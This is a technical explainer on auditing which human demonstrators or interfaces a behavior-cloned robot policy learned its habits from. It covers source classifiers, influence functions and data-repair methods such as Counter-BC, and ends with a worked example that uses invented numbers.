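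On a simulated task of opening a door with a robot hand, one reinforcement learning agent succeeded in 96% of runs but scored −0.06 for similarity to people, measured with dynamic time warping (DTW), so it was no closer to them than a random agent. The same method scored 0.76 and succeeded in 93% of runs when it could only choose among short movements learned from people. A cloned agent scored only 0.18, but it opened the door in just 2% of runs, so its low score may reflect failure more than style. The researchers had only 25 human demonstrations per task and kept just a tenth of them for testing.

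People's judgments roughly agreed with the distances. When 19 evaluators saw one video of a person and one of an agent, they mistook the agent for the person 39% of the time when it was the restricted version and 24% of the time when it was the unrestricted one, averaged over four tasks.

An auditor usually cares more about which people a policy resembles than about whether it resembles people in general. To find out, the auditor can compare each rollout's distance to one operator's demonstrations with its distance to another's.

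### Training a classifier to name the source

A classifier can combine many small differences that no single measure would reveal. The auditor trains several policies on each source of demonstrations, collects their rollouts, and trains the classifier to predict which source each rollout's policy learned from. Hegde and colleagues found clusters in the robomimic recordings. This method goes further because it tests the trained policies and measures how accurately the classifier identifies their sources.

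Published examples come from language agents. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes classifiers that identify the model behind a web-browsing agent from the order and timing of its actions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this for coding agents, and attributes about 28% of the evidence to how an agent organizes its work. In one example, one model replies right after editing a file, while another rereads the file before replying. These classifiers identify the model, not the people or models it learned from. A literature search found no published test that traces a robot's rollouts to the source of its demonstrations.

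Accuracy in predicting an agent's actions means little without a baseline. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a program correctly predicted one coding agent's next action 73% of the time and another's 50% of the time, but the first figure was only 8 points above its baseline and the second was 33 points above its own.

For a source classifier, the auditor can get a baseline by shuffling the labels and training again. The shuffle should give all of a policy's rollouts the same new label, because otherwise the classifier may appear to identify a source when it has only learned to recognize individual policies. With three policies per source, there are only 10 ways to divide the six policies into two equal groups, so even a perfect result has a 1 in 10 chance of arising by luck. With five per source, there are 126 ways, which lowers that chance to 1 in 126.

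Testing the classifier on a task it hasn't seen shows whether the difference between the two sources is general. A classifier trained on rollouts with mugs might only have learned that one operator approached mugs from the left. If it also works on bowls, the sources probably differ in something broader.

A classifier can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with behavior. If one group of operators worked near a window, a classifier trained on the images may be able to tell the groups apart by brightness alone. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mistake. A robot had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually came with a white background, so the policy often pulled horizontally in front of white even when that made the upper book fall. An existing method, which trains a classifier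 to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, seemed to pick out the upper book instead of the misleading background, although the book was simply present in the failures.

Several precautions help rule this out:

- Run every policy on the same robot, in the same scenes, in random order.
- Give the classifier joint movements but no images.
- Train a second classifier on only the first image, before the robot moves. It should do no better than chance.
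- Compare runs of similar length, so that the classifier can't rely on duration alone.

### Establishing the cause

Even a reliable classifier doesn't show which part of the demonstrations caused a habit. The most direct test is to retrain without one source, or with another source in its place. The total number of demonstrations should stay the same, because a policy can also change when it has less data. Each version needs several training runs.

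With 50 operators, this would take 50 sets of training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the speed $\theta$, and ten demonstrations of equal weight. Nine move at 10 centimeters a second and one stands still. Training on squared error gives the average speed, $\theta = 9$. If the loss for one demonstration is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, its slope for the still demonstration is $9 - 0 = 9$, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Removing one of ten demonstrations then changes the speed by about

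$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{9}{1} = 0.9$$

The estimate is therefore 9.9, close to the true answer of 10.

*CUPID* extends this to a robot's success. For a demonstration $\xi$, the influence is

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

The last factor is the slope of the loss on the demonstration, and $H$ is the curvature of the whole training loss. Together with the minus sign, they say how the policy's parameters would move if the demonstration counted for slightly more. The factor $\nabla_\theta J$ says how that movement would change $J$, the average result of a run. Agia and colleagues can't calculate this factor directly, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot, so they estimate the influence from rollouts:

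1. Run the policy and score each run 1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in a run, estimate how much more likely it would become if the demonstration counted for more.
3. Add up these estimates over the run and multiply the total by the run's score.
4. Average over all runs.

A demonstration gets a high value if it encourages the actions in successful runs and discourages those in failed ones.

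The derivation also holds for scores other than success. An auditor could score each run by its number of pauses, minus the average, to estimate which demonstrations make the policy pause. Agia and colleagues didn't test this, so the auditor would need to check the estimates by retraining the policy.

The researchers checked their own influence estimates that way. In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up, but the cloned policy always slid it. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, sliding failed every time. They then used the influence estimates to choose new training sets, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84–88% of runs. A quality-based filter failed here because it rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations lower, so the policies kept sliding the bin.

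In the book experiment, the same method raised success from 44% to 84%. The tests were small, with 25 runs for each policy on a real robot. They also support only the choice of the training set as a whole, and don't test whether the estimate for each demonstration is accurate. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so there may not always be a harmful group to find.

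The calculation takes a lot of computing time for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts this from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26 for a model with billions of parameters by compressing the slopes and approximating the curvature. In tests on six tasks with a real robot, a policy trained on the two thirds of the demonstrations that the method selected succeeded in 68.0% of 150 runs, compared with 60.0% for all the data and 50.0% for a random two thirds. The 18-point advantage over random selection is unlikely to be luck (95% interval about 7 to 29 points), but the 8-point advantage over using all the data could be (about −3 to 19).

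*TUCO* (2026) applies influence functions to choosing simulated demonstrations for a real robot. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes a version that estimates how each demonstration affects prediction error on held-out demonstrations, rather than success. This version is less suitable for finding habits because a demonstration that teaches a needless pause will count as helpful if the held-out demonstrations contain the same pause.

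### Predicting traits from the training data

For language agents, some methods try to predict from the training data which traits a model will acquire. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that uses *persona vectors*. A trait, such as flattery, corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activations, and software can find that direction from a description of the trait. The auditor then checks how far each training example's activations lie from the original model's own along that direction:

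$$\Delta = (h_{\text{example}} - h_{\text{model}})\cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the direction for the trait and the two $h$ terms are the activations. An example with a large positive $\Delta$ is likely to strengthen the trait, even if its text would pass an ordinary filter.

An auditor can also have a language model read the dataset and predict how training on it would change another model's behavior, including on unrelated requests. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for this, which require each prediction to be specific enough to test and to point to a feature of the data. If the auditor writes down the predictions before training, they have a list of habits to check afterwards and can't adjust it to fit the results.

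Both methods look for traits such as tone and vocabulary, so they could help audit reasoning that one model writes for another. But a preference for menus over shortcuts may not correspond to a clear direction or be obvious in a sample of the data, so counting menu selections directly is more reliable.

Some methods trace an unwanted behavior back to the training examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests one by hiding a few examples that teach a known bad behavior among many ordinary ones, then checking whether the method ranks the hidden examples highest. Robot teams could test an audit the same way with a harmless habit, for example by adding an extra turn of the wrist to 20 demonstrations. If the audit misses the wrist turn, it probably can't rule out other habits taught by a similar number of demonstrations.

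### Repairing the data

Filtering is the simplest fix, but it can delete useful behavior, such as leaning over to look for a block or pausing to check a grip. Before deleting anything, the auditor should watch a sample of the flagged demonstrations and note whether the camera captured new information and whether the next action depended on it. The auditor should also test the retrained policy on a task that requires looking, such as one where the object starts out hidden.

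Engineers can keep all the data by labeling each demonstration with its source. They train the policy with the operator or interface as an extra input, and at deployment they set that input to the most suitable source. In the example of six operators, a policy given a brisk operator's label would pause with probability 0.05 instead of 0.23. However, the label covers all of a source's habits, so choosing a brisk operator could also mean losing a careful operator's habit of testing the grip.

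Changing the interface keeps a habit out of new recordings, and is the best choice if the habit comes from the device rather than the person using it. It does not remove the habit from recordings a team already has.

Another option is to infer what the demonstrator meant. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, propose a method, Counter-BC, that treats each recorded action as an approximate record of the intended one. For an action $a$ in state $s$, it considers every action within a radius $\Delta$:

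$$C(s,a) = \{a' : \lVert a' - a\rVert \le \Delta\}$$

The training loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks any one action inside this set. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, the policy drifts toward actions that fit many neighboring demonstrations. If two operators in nearly the same state push sideways at speeds of 0.3 and 0.5, a radius of 0.2 allows the policy to push at 0.4 in both cases.

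Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, and many sometimes missed the puck. Policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often, and took less time per hit, than those trained with ordinary cloning or two other methods. In simulations, a moderate radius helped, but a large one made the policy simpler than people had intended and could make it worse than ordinary cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when the largest possible action is 1.

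Counter-BC removes inconsistencies between demonstrations, so it can leave shared habits in place. If every operator overshoots by the same amount, the simplest explanation of the data is that they meant to. Counter-BC could also remove a deliberate grip test. If a person shakes a jar by pushing at 0.3 one way and then 0.3 the other, a radius of 0.4 is wide enough for holding still to fit both actions.

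### A worked audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a robot to take mugs and bowls from a shelf, where a box sometimes hides them. Operators 1 and 2 recorded 200 demonstrations with a joystick, and operators 3 and 4 recorded 200 with a leader arm. The joystick demonstrations have longer paths (1.40 meters versus 1.10) and more pauses (4.0 per demonstration versus 1.5).

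The team trains five policies on each set and runs all ten on the same robot from the same starting positions. The joystick policies average 1.42 meters and 3.0 pauses, and the leader-arm policies average 1.18 meters and 2.0 pauses. The retention ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 for path length and 1.0/2.5 = 0.4 for pauses.

Next, the team trains a classifier on the joint movements in the mug runs and tests it on the bowl runs, where it identifies the right source 78% of the time. The team repeats the test for the other 125 ways of dividing the ten policies into two groups, and accuracy never exceeds 66%. A classifier given only the first image is right 51% of the time, so the scene doesn't explain the result.

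The habits could still come from either the people or the devices. The operators therefore swap interfaces and record the same tasks again, and the team trains new policies:

| Operators | Interface | Path, demonstrations | Path, policies | Pauses, demonstrations | Pauses, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Joystick | 1.40 m | 1.42 m | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 and 4 | Leader arm | 1.10 m | 1.18 m | 1.5 | 2.0 |
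| 1 and 2 | Leader arm | 1.12 m | 1.19 m | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 and 4 | Joystick | 1.38 m | 1.40 m | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The long paths are associated with the joystick and the pauses with operators 1 and 2, so a better interface would shorten the paths but leave most of the pauses.

To find out which demonstrations teach the policy to pause, the team estimates each one's influence on the number of pauses and watches the 40 with the highest values. In 26 of them, the operator stops to look behind the box. In the other 14, the operator stops in front of a mug already in full view.

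The team first tries removing every pause from the data of operators 1 and 2. With the mug in view, the policy's success rate hardly changes, from 86% to 87%. With the mug behind the box, it falls from 80% to 52%. The team then restores the pauses and removes only those in which the camera sees nothing new and the gripper isn't closing. Success with a hidden mug rises to 79%, and the policies trained on this data pause 2.2 times per run instead of 3.0. For new recordings, all four operators use the leader arm.
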